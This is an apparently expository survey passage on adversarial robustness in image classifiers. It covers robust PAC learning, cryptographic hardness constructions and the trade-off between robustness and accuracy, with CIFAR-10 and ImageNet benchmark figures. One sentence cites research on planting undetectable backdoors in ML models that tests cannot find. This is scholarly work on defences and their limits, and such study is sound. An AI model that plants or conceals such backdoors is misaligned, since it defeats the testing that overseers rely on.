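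Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The human estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every attacked image that the network did. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images explain why the ceiling is below 100% but not why networks do worse than people.

Work from 2025 is consistent with the view that scale helps mainly when combined with adversarial training. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that the robustness of networks that search for relevant texts followed a smooth scaling law in model and data size after adversarial training, but no reliable law without it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeed about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in parameters, largely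 regardless of training method. However, that average includes random perturbations, masks, image corruptions and similar changes, but no attacks that follow the network's gradient.

### Learning under any distribution

The Gaussian theorem covers one kind of data, whereas probably approximately correct (PAC) learning requires a guarantee that holds for every distribution. It starts from a hypothesis class, a set of classifiers such as all half-spaces or all settings of one network's weights. With probability at least 1 − β, the learner must find a classifier whose error rate is within α of the best in the class. In robust PAC learning, an input counts as an error if any allowed perturbation of it causes a misclassification.

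The VC dimension v of a class is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Half-planes can label three points at the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they can't label any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. If some classifier in the class makes no errors, ordinary learning needs on the order of (v + log(1/β))/α examples. A learner that picks any member of the class with the fewest training errors needs close to this many. Such a learner is proper, meaning it always outputs a member of the class. An improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote over several members.

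*PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) defined an adversarial VC dimension, which limits how many examples robust learning needs. It equals the ordinary VC dimension for half-spaces under norm-bounded attacks, but can be larger or smaller for other classes.

The equality for half-spaces is consistent with the Gaussian result. In 3,072 dimensions, a guarantee that covers the hardest distribution requires thousands of examples with or without an attacker. The Gaussian example needed far fewer, one for clean accuracy and no more than 25 for robust accuracy. Robust accuracy can therefore require many more examples than clean accuracy on easy data without raising the worst-case requirement.

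### When fitting the training data robustly isn't enough

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that proper learners can fail even when the VC dimension is 1. A version of their construction uses 300 inputs, all labeled +1 and so far apart that their allowed perturbations never overlap. Each classifier outputs +1 everywhere except at 100 points, each an allowed perturbation of a different input, so it is vulnerable on those 100 inputs and robust on the other 200. The class contains a classifier for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers output −1 at the same point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

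Suppose the data come only from the 200 inputs on which one particular classifier is robust, and the learner sees 100 examples. The learner must choose a classifier from the class, and each one is vulnerable on 100 of the 300 inputs. It can choose one that is robust on the inputs it has seen, but it can't tell which of the others belong to the data. If the 200 were picked at random, they will include on average at least 50 of the inputs on which the chosen classifier is vulnerable, so its error rate under attack will average at least 25%. Montasser and colleagues combined ever larger versions of this construction into a single class on which every proper learner fails, however many examples it gets. Minimising robust training error, which adversarial training approximates, is a proper method, so it fails too.

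A majority vote solves this example. If three different classifiers are robust on the training data, no two of them share a weak spot, so at least two output +1 at every point. The vote is robust on all 300 inputs, although it isn't in the class. The 2019 paper also proved that some improper learner works for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed perturbations. The number of examples in its guarantee could grow exponentially with v.

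Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, then found a learner that uses close to the fewest possible examples for any class and attacker. It uses a graph of possible datasets. Two datasets are linked if they differ in only one example, the two versions of that example have opposite labels, and a perturbation can turn both into the same input. The learner must mislabel that input for one of the two datasets, and it spreads these errors so that no dataset has too many. A dimension derived from the graph determines which classes are robustly learnable.

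*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) points out that the VC dimension doesn't determine how much data robust learning needs. If an attacker can turn any input into any other, only a constant classifier can be robust, so learning is trivial even if the class has infinite VC dimension. The paper also notes that the dimension from 2022 relies on a graph that may be infinite, and that known bounds in terms of VC dimension were still exponential.

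### The 2026 proofs

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) replaced the exponential bound with one proportional to v. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result and extended it, without extra logarithmic factors, to cases where no classifier in the class is perfect. Both papers are recent preprints and use versions of bagging, which trains many classifiers on random parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

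In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part keeps every training example with probability 1/2, and a member of the class is fitted robustly to it. Their proof counts how many of m training examples the vote would get wrong under attack if it were trained without them. Call this number q, and for each such example fix one perturbed version that fools the vote. When some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the argument is as follows:

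1. The vote trained without the example is wrong, so at least half of the parts that omit the example produce a wrong classifier. That is at least a quarter of all parts.
2. It follows by averaging that at least one part in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong on q/5 or more of the fixed points.
3. On q points, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most M patterns of errors, where M is about (2.72·q/v)^v. At least one part in 16M therefore produces the same pattern, with q/5 or more errors.
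4. A classifier is never wrong on an example it has been robustly fitted to. Every part that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most one part in 2^(q/5) does.

So 2^(q/5) can't exceed 16M. The left side grows much faster with q than the right, so q ≤ 60v. A new input is like a training example that the learner left out, so the average error rate under attack is at most about 60v/m. For half-spaces in 3,072 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this bound requires about 18 million examples. The theorem establishes how the number of examples needed grows, but its constant is far too large to guide practice.

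Voting also requires many classifiers. Montasser showed that some classes with VC dimension v require at least 2^(v+1) − 1 rounds of robust fitting, no matter how many examples the learner has.

Aiming for weaker robustness can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a class for which robustness to every perturbation requires more examples than ordinary learning, by an arbitrarily large factor. Requiring robustness to all but a small share of perturbations removes this extra factor, but it excludes the rare perturbations that an attacker looks for.

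### Does a shortage of data explain the remaining gap?

A shortage of data can't be the main reason standard training produces fragile networks. Carmon and colleagues trained a standard network with half a million extra images, and it still had no robust accuracy. Larger datasets of this kind evidently don't make networks robust when training doesn't reward resistance to perturbations.

The case that too little data causes errors is much stronger for the errors that remain after adversarial training. The network that Schmidt and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was robust on its training images but not on new ones, and adding training images has repeatedly raised robust accuracy since then. Better architectures and training settings also contributed, so more data explains only part of the improvement.

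Generated images complicate this explanation. CIFAR-10 generators usually learn from the same 50,000 photographs available to the classifier, so they add no new photographs. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% robust accuracy with a network trained entirely on generated images. Much of the information needed for robustness must therefore already be in the original dataset, but adversarial training on that dataset doesn't extract it. This suggests that both the learning method and the amount of data limit robustness.

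The PAC results give a possible reason, since robustly fitting the training data with a single classifier can fail where a vote among several succeeds. They don't show that this happens on photographs. The VC dimension of a large network generally exceeds 50,000, the number of training images in CIFAR-10, so the guarantees give no useful bound for a network trained on that dataset. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest combining adversarially trained networks by a method like theirs, but leave open whether this would improve robust accuracy on new images or reduce robust overfitting.

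## Computational hardness of robust learning

In the third of the four possibilities that Bubeck and colleagues list, the training data are enough to identify a robust classifier, but no algorithm can find it in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, a learner could test every classifier on a list of N candidates and keep the one with the fewest training errors under attack. If the list contains a robust classifier, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to log N. For N = 2^3,072, log N is only about 2,100, but the learner has to test all 2^3,072 candidates.

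Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size (polynomial time). Several groups have built tasks for which a robust classifier exists but no efficient algorithm, or none in a broad class, can learn one.

### Learning from averages

Proving that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem is difficult, so Bubeck and colleagues restricted the learner to the statistical query model. In this model, the learner picks a function with values between 0 and 1 and receives the function's average over each class, with a small error, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent, logistic regression and support vector machines fit this model, but the nearest-neighbour method does not. The only known problems that are exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other methods involve linear equations over finite fields.

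The task uses pairs of distributions with nearly the same low-order moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on). For example, one distribution takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each, and another takes 0 with probability 2/3 and ±√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both match the mean, variance and third moment of a standard Gaussian, yet every value of one is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other. Distributions with more values can match more moments, but the gap between them shrinks.

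Bubeck and colleagues choose a set of hidden directions in the input space. Along each hidden direction, inputs of the first class follow one such distribution and inputs of the second class follow the other, both slightly blurred. In all other directions, both classes are Gaussian. Anyone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly, because the classes differ along most of them at once. But each query can distinguish the classes for only a tiny share of the exponentially many possible sets of directions, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.

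At this point even ordinary learning is hard. Adding one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other makes it easy, because a linear classifier can read the label from that coordinate. But an attacker who can change the coordinate by ρ can erase this difference, which leaves the learner with the original hard problem. The added coordinate is an extreme case of what Ilyas and colleagues call a useful, non-robust feature.

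### Tasks built from cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the statistical query model with a cryptographic assumption, so its result covers every efficient algorithm. A pseudo-random generator is a function that quickly stretches a short random seed into a longer string, which no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one.

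Suppose one class consists of random strings of 3,072 bits and the other consists of a pseudorandom generator's outputs from 1,536-bit seeds. The outputs are so rare that a random string almost always differs from all of them in more than 300 bits. A classifier that checks for an output within 150 bits would withstand 150 flipped bits, but it might have to search 2^1,536 seeds, and no efficient classifier can do better than guessing. Bubeck and colleagues therefore amended the first of their four possibilities to include the case where a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run.

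They then used a generator whose secret key is the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone who knows the factors can recognise the outputs quickly, but a learner who sees only examples would have to break a standard cryptographic assumption to beat guessing. Again, even ordinary learning is hard until they add a coordinate that reveals the label.

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan pointed out in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) that a classifier can use this key to recognise only exact outputs. To classify an altered string, it has to try undoing every combination of bit flips. A 3,072-bit string has about 5 billion combinations of three flips and about 10²⁸ of ten, so the method is efficient only for a small, fixed number of flips.

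They avoided the problem with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so a decoder can recover it after some bits change. They also used a pseudo-random function F, whose value on a new x looks like a coin toss to anyone without its secret key. Each input starts with its label, 0 or 1, followed by an encoded message of m bits. The message is (x, F(x)) in class 0 and (x, 1 − F(x)) in class 1.

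Someone with the key can decode the message, compute F(x) and compare, even after m/8 bits are flipped. An ordinary learner reads only the first bit. If an attacker sets that bit to 0, every efficiently learned classifier can only guess. With m = 3,072, some classifier withstands 384 flipped bits, but a single flip defeats every classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

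In a second task from the same paper, class 0 contains the codewords of a random code, and class 1 contains the same strings with every bit flipped. An efficient learner can even learn to generate new examples of both classes. But random noise is a sufficient attack, because separating the noisy strings requires solving the learning parity with noise problem, which cryptographers believe is hard.

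| Task | Ordinary learning | Robust learning | What an efficient robust classifier withstands, given the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden directions | Hard for statistical queries | Hard for statistical queries | A perturbation of fixed length |
| Hidden directions, label coordinate added | Easy | Hard for statistical queries | A perturbation of fixed length |
| Generator with a key | Hard | Hard | A fixed number of flips |
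| Generator with a key, label coordinate added | Easy | Hard | A fixed number of flips |
| Encoded pseudo-random function, label bit added | Easy | Hard | m/8 flips |
| Random code | Easy | Hard | About √m flips |

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, showed that such a construction can be simple. They take any task that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, repeat each input bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label as a last bit. An attacker who flips k bits can't change the majority value among the copies of any bit, so a robust classifier exists. But the attacker can flip the last bit, so a robust learner can't rely on it, and an efficient one would also solve the original hard task.

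### Why hardness would yield encryption

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a robust classifier exists for a two-class task, but an efficient attacker can perturb inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier does much better than guessing. The perturbed inputs from the two classes then have very different distributions, since the robust classifier separates them, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the distributions apart. Cryptographers can use any such pair of distributions to build one-way functions, and can use those to build secret-key encryption.

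Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or the task can be used to build new cryptography. In some cases, such a task would give a weak form of public-key encryption. To send a bit, the sender would draw a fresh example of the matching class and perturb it, and the receiver would read the bit with a robust classifier. Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying images led to cryptography. They suggest that whenever a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably an efficient algorithm for finding it that researchers haven't discovered yet.

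This optimism depends on a strict definition of hardness, in which one attacker, fixed in advance, defeats every efficient learner. Attacks on image classifiers, however, are usually recomputed for each network. If the attacker may query the classifier it is attacking, nobody knows how to derive one-way functions from the hardness of robust learning. Learning robust image classifiers could therefore be hard in this weaker sense without yielding any cryptography.

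The gap in accuracy can be smaller than in the constructed tasks. The theorem assumes a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of perturbed inputs, while efficient learners are right on at most 60%. With two equally common classes and the same 90% classifier, the proof's constants would allow efficient learners any accuracy below 82%.

### How the definition of an error changes the answer

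Gourdeau and colleagues compare two definitions of robustness for n-bit inputs. Under "constant in the ball", a classifier errs if its answer on a perturbed input differs from the original input's true label, whereas "exact in the ball" compares that answer with the perturbed input's own true label.

The difference is large for parity, where the label indicates whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Flipping one of those bits changes the true label, so the correct rule fails on every input under the first definition and on none under the second.

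The second definition has its own difficulty, because the learner has to be right on inputs that never occur in the data. Suppose the label equals either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules are perfectly accurate on the data, but they disagree once either bit is flipped, and no amount of data can show which is correct. Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to show that, under the second definition, no class with more than two rules is learnable from a reasonable number of examples for all distributions, even if the adversary can flip only one bit. This doesn't contradict the guarantees that Montasser and colleagues proved for every class of finite VC dimension, because those guarantees use the original input's label.

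Restricting the input distribution can make robust learning easier. A monotone conjunction outputs 1 only if every bit in some hidden set is 1. If the n-bit inputs are uniformly random, an efficient learner can withstand a number of bit flips proportional to log n, but not a number that grows faster than log n.

Suppose n = 1,000 and an input has the label 1 only if all 40 bits in a hidden set are ones. Only about one input in a trillion meets this condition, so a learner that always answers 0 is almost never wrong. The learner also can't tell from the training data whether the hidden set is this one or a disjoint set of 40 bits. But more than half of all inputs have at least 20 ones in a given set, so an attacker who can flip 20 bits can usually reach an input on which the two rules disagree. Averaged over the two rules, any learner's error rate under attack is therefore at least about 25%.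 This limit comes from a shortage of informative examples, so more computing power wouldn't remove it. An attacker limited to about log n flips can't use this strategy, because a set too large to show up in the data is also too large for the attacker to fill with ones.

### When the attacker has limited computing power

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier, as Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They start with any task that has a vulnerable classifier and attach a digital signature to each input. The new classifier checks the signature and reports tampering if it is invalid. Altering an input without being detected therefore requires forging a signature, which is infeasible for an efficient attacker. Each input also carries the key for checking its signature, encoded so that replacing the key would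 take more changes than the attacker is allowed.

Adversarial examples still exist because the altered input has a valid signature short enough to count as a small change. An attacker with unlimited time could find this signature by exhaustive search. In another construction, where the classifier must always give a label, efficient attackers almost never fool it, but an attacker with unlimited time can raise its error rate to about 50%.

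Garg and colleagues also proved that any such gap between efficient and unlimited attackers requires problems that are hard on average. For some tasks, the gap can't be large. Their paper cites a proof by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that efficient attackers can find adversarial examples when an input's entries are independent and the size of a perturbation is the number of entries changed. Limits on an attacker's computation don't protect standard networks, because photographs don't come with signatures and gradient attacks fool these networks within a few steps.

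Computational hardness also limits what testing can establish. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient tests may be unable to distinguish a robust classifier from one that has an adversarial example near every input.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit the computing power of both sides. Their attacker may submit any input, not just a slightly perturbed one, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious. They proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of two things:

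- a defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's computing power
- a single attack that fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing power, and that defenders flag about as often as natural inputs

The guarantees are modest. In one version, the attack causes errors on only 10% of its inputs, while the defence may be wrong on up to 25%.

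Gluch and colleagues built a task with such an attack by again making the label visible in each natural input, next to an encrypted copy. The attacker replaces the visible label with a random bit. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that the either-or result fails for some tasks with many valid answers when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller.

### Are photographs hard in this sense?

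These tasks prove that computational hardness can cause adversarial examples, but their designers built in the hardness deliberately. When an attacker removes the revealing coordinate, an efficient learner can find no other pattern that predicts the label. In photographs, however, adversarial training finds patterns that survive small perturbations. The best CIFAR-10 networks classify most test images correctly even under attack, and training them takes far less computation than an exponential search would. Computational hardness therefore can't be the main reason that standard training produces fragile image classifiers.

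Computational hardness could still limit how far adversarial training can go. People recognise photographs quickly and mostly resist small perturbations, so a fast robust classifier apparently exists. But this doesn't show that one is easy to learn from examples, since people are born with a visual system that evolution has shaped. The theorems don't settle the question either, because they describe how running time grows with input size and set no limit for a fixed size, such as images of 32 × 32 pixels.

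The most convincing evidence of hardness would be a proof that an efficient robust learner for realistic images could be used to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether robust learning is hard for natural distributions, and note that researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

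Researchers could also look for evidence of hardness by fixing one efficient attack in advance and letting learners train on as many of its perturbed images as they liked. If people still labelled the images correctly while every learner stayed near chance, that would suggest the task is hard in Degwekar and colleagues' sense, though a better learner could always overturn the result. Another test would measure how the compute needed to reach a fixed level of robust accuracy grows with image size. Exponential growth, with plenty of data available, would point to hardness. An algorithm that matched people under attack using a practical amount of compute would show that CIFAR-10, at least, is not hard in practice.

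## Whether robustness and accuracy conflict

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. There are three possible reasons: no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust, one exists but the available data aren't enough to learn it, or the data are enough but current training methods fail to find it. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

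Some of the early evidence for a conflict was correlational. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve for ℓ∞ attacks, the perturbation an attacker needs is roughly half as large at 80% accuracy as at 70%. But clean and robust accuracy have both risen since 2018 among the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, so the pattern isn't universal.

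### A task with a built-in conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task on which the conflict is unavoidable. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1, a strong feature that equals y 95% of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature is Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Let η be 3/√d. The expected average of the weak features is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the sign of the average gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 6/√d can move the expected average to three standard deviations on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. For d = 3,072, that change is only 0.11 per feature, far too small to reverse the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time with or without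 the attack.

No classifier can have both advantages. If an attacker raises all the weak features of a negative example by 2η, and its strong feature is correct, the result looks exactly like an unaltered positive example whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to call this input negative to be robust, but positive to be accurate on unaltered data. Since the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, a classifier's robust accuracy can be at most 19 times its clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

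More data can't change this, because the proof is about the distribution itself. The weak features are an early version of what Ilyas and colleagues later called non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues found similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Standard training on only the pixels that correlated well with the label gave a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

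### The two parts of robust error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error rate under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. For the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, natural error is 6.3% and boundary error is 20.0%, for a total of 26.3%.

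The equation holds for every classifier, so it doesn't imply a trade-off. Moving the boundary away from the data can reduce the boundary error without raising the natural error. But it does suggest a training method, TRADES, with a separate term for each part. TRADES minimises the average of

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ)·max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)),

where x′ ranges over the allowed perturbed versions of x. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images, and the second penalises answers that change nearby. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between them. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one network design on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

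| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.2 | 89.6 | 37.7 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

As the weight grows, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 increases robust accuracy by 11 points and lowers clean accuracy by less than 2, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 0.4 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points over the whole range of weights.

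These figures come from one network and one training method. A different network can do better on both measures, or better on one and almost as well on the other. With a larger network, Zhang and colleagues reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.4% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy was about 8 points higher than the smaller network's, and the clean accuracy was nearly the same.

### Exact trade-off curves

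For simple models, theorists can calculate the best trade-off that any method could achieve. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, did this for a model that predicts a number instead of a class. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and the correct output is θ₀·x plus noise of variance σ². A model with weights θ has a mean squared error of

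s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖².

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can add ε‖θ‖ to the size of every prediction error, which raises the mean squared error to

s² + ε²‖θ‖² + 2√(2/π)·ε‖θ‖·s.

Large weights therefore help the attacker, and the weights that best balance the errors with and without an attack are all scaled-down copies of θ₀. Suppose σ and ‖θ₀‖ are both 1 and ε is 0.5. With the true weights, the error is 1 without an attack and 2.05 with one. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 changes these errors to 1.01 and 1.93. Multiplying them by about 0.52 gives the lowest error under attack, 1.76, but raises the error without an attack to 1.23. This trade-off remains even with unlimited data and computation.

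The result doesn't carry over directly to classification, because shrinking a linear classifier's weights doesn't move its decision boundary. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues derived the best robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes and found a trade-off that grows when some classes are more common than others. For two classes with means ±μ and the same covariance, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives a closed formula for the best robust classifier, which is the ordinary best classifier for a problem in which the attacker has already moved the two means towards each other.

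Suppose two classes have means of +2 and −2 along one line and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can shift inputs by up to 1. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is at zero with or without an attacker, so robustness and accuracy don't conflict. If 90% of inputs are positive, the best boundary is at −0.55 without an attacker and −1.10 with one. Moving the boundary from −0.55 to −1.10 raises robust accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% but lowers clean accuracy from 98.8% to 98.1%. The drop in clean accuracy comes from the rarer class, where it falls from 93% to 82%.

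### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict on real images. If inputs of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is perfectly accurate and robust. This is a simple case of the separation condition that Pal and colleagues later used.

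They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with random labels. The table shows the smallest distance found in each dataset, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | 2ε for the attack size considered | Smallest distance, true labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.812 | 0.290 |
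| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.220 | 0.098 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.110 | 0.102 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the true labels, every distance is well above 2ε once a few duplicate or very noisy images are removed from two of the datasets. But for three of the four datasets, the distance also exceeds 2ε with random labels. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for those randomly labelled samples too, although nobody could predict random labels on new images. Separation within a sample is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can be accurate and robust on the whole distribution.

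Even a sample from the task that Tsipras and colleagues built would pass this test. With 3,072 weak features, 50,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, the closest pair with different labels would typically be about 3.9 apart, while the attacker needs to change each feature by only 0.11. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the task's distribution isn't separated, because its Gaussians overlap, but measuring distances in a sample wouldn't reveal the overlap. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution.

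They also trained networks directly on the test images, and on CIFAR-10 reached 100% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. This confirms that an ordinary network design can represent an accurate and robust classifier for 10,000 images, but it doesn't show whether one exists that also works on new images.

Their comparison of training and test accuracy is more informative. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was far more robust on its training images than on test images. Its clean accuracy also differed, at 99.8% on training images and 83.5% on test images. Robust training had barely reduced clean accuracy on the training images, so much of the loss appeared only on new images.

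Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, improved both clean and robust accuracy for networks trained with TRADES. On SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5% and robust accuracy from 58.1% to 63.2% at one setting. The corresponding gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.2 and 3.7 points. These results come from single runs tested with a ten-step attack, but they show that standard training methods had not reached the best possible trade-off.

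### When correct examples make a model worse

A model can lose accuracy after training on perturbed examples even when all their labels are correct and the true rule fits them perfectly. In one small regression example of this, the inputs have three independent coordinates with mean zero, and the correct output is x₁ + x₃. The first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 9.

Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. The linear rule with the smallest weights that fits this example is x₃. Its mean squared error on new inputs is 1, because it ignores x₁. Now add a perturbed copy, (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), whose correct output is also 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give the rule 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. The first two coordinates get equal weight because they are equal in both examples. The error rises to 2.5 because x₂ varies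 a lot on new inputs but doesn't affect the correct output.

Unlabelled inputs solve this problem because the learner can use them to estimate how much each coordinate varies. Suppose the learner must still fit both examples, but otherwise keeps its outputs on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to those of the original rule. It then learns 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ + x₃, and the error falls to 0.1, lower than before the perturbed copy was added.

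*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses the same principle in its version of robust self-training, which trains the robust network to match a standard network's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of extra images. On CIFAR-10, extra images have reduced the loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. Carmon and colleagues' robust network was still almost 7 points less accurate on clean images than a standard network trained with the same extra data.

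Other results suggest that more data can make the conflict between robustness and accuracy easier to see. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, but reduced it when there were many. Javanmard and colleagues derived the same pattern for linear regression. With fewer examples than parameters, moderate adversarial training lowers the ordinary error by limiting overfitting. With ten examples per parameter, that benefit almost disappears.

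These findings are compatible. Extra data can remove the part of the accuracy loss that comes from learning the wrong rule, but it also helps a standard model use weak patterns that a robust model has to ignore.

### What should count as an error?

The usual definition of robust error assumes that a small perturbation never changes the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this assumption fails for every input. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε. The true rule makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has an error rate of 50% with or without an attack, so its robust error is lower than the true rule's.

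Pang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the trade-off may come from defining robustness by whether a model's output on a perturbed input matches the original label. They propose comparing the output with the true class probabilities at the perturbed input instead. Under that definition, the true rule for the stripes makes no errors.

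The new definition also nearly removes the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task, because most of the attacked inputs are more likely to belong to the other class. But this doesn't help a defender who needs the original label. When people still see the original object in a perturbed photograph, the original label remains the right standard. The new definition matters mainly for images close to the border between two classes.

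Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite of ordinary adversarial examples, where a small change alters the input's true class but the model keeps its answer. Training a model to ignore all changes of size ε can encourage this failure. Bartoldson and colleagues reported that attacks turned nearly 3% of the CIFAR-10 test images into clear pictures of another class, so the usual benchmark sometimes marks the answer people would give as wrong.

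### The accuracy gap today

*VanillaBench* compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with standard ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category and the best standard model, with accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between robust and standard models of identical design.

| Benchmark | Most robust model, clean | Most robust model, under attack | Best standard model, clean | Average loss, same design |
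|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 99.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 96.1 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 8.5 |

The four most robust models all use MeanSparse, and an adapted attack lowered its CIFAR-10 score under ℓ∞ attacks by about two points. The last column leaves out models that *VanillaBench* could match only to a similar design. For one CIFAR-100 model, the figure taken from the similar design appears to be a CIFAR-10 accuracy, which would greatly exaggerate the loss in accuracy.

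The loss in accuracy is smallest for the weakest attack and largest on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In the main CIFAR-10 category, the smallest loss against the best standard model is 4.3 points, from a system that combines a robust classifier with a standard one. In two cases, a robust model slightly outperformed the standard model it was matched with.

The gap in clean accuracy between robust and standard models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly listed robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best standard accuracy rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.

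It is unclear how much large-scale pretraining would help robust models. Many of the best standard models are pretrained on very large image collections, whereas RobustBench lists 29 of its 30 robust ImageNet models as using no extra training data. Part of the gap between robust models and the best standard models may reflect this difference in data rather than a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. The newest robust model in the comparison dates from 2024, so we can't tell from the comparison how well more recent pretrained networks would perform with adversarial training.

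## Whether the theories explain attacks on language models

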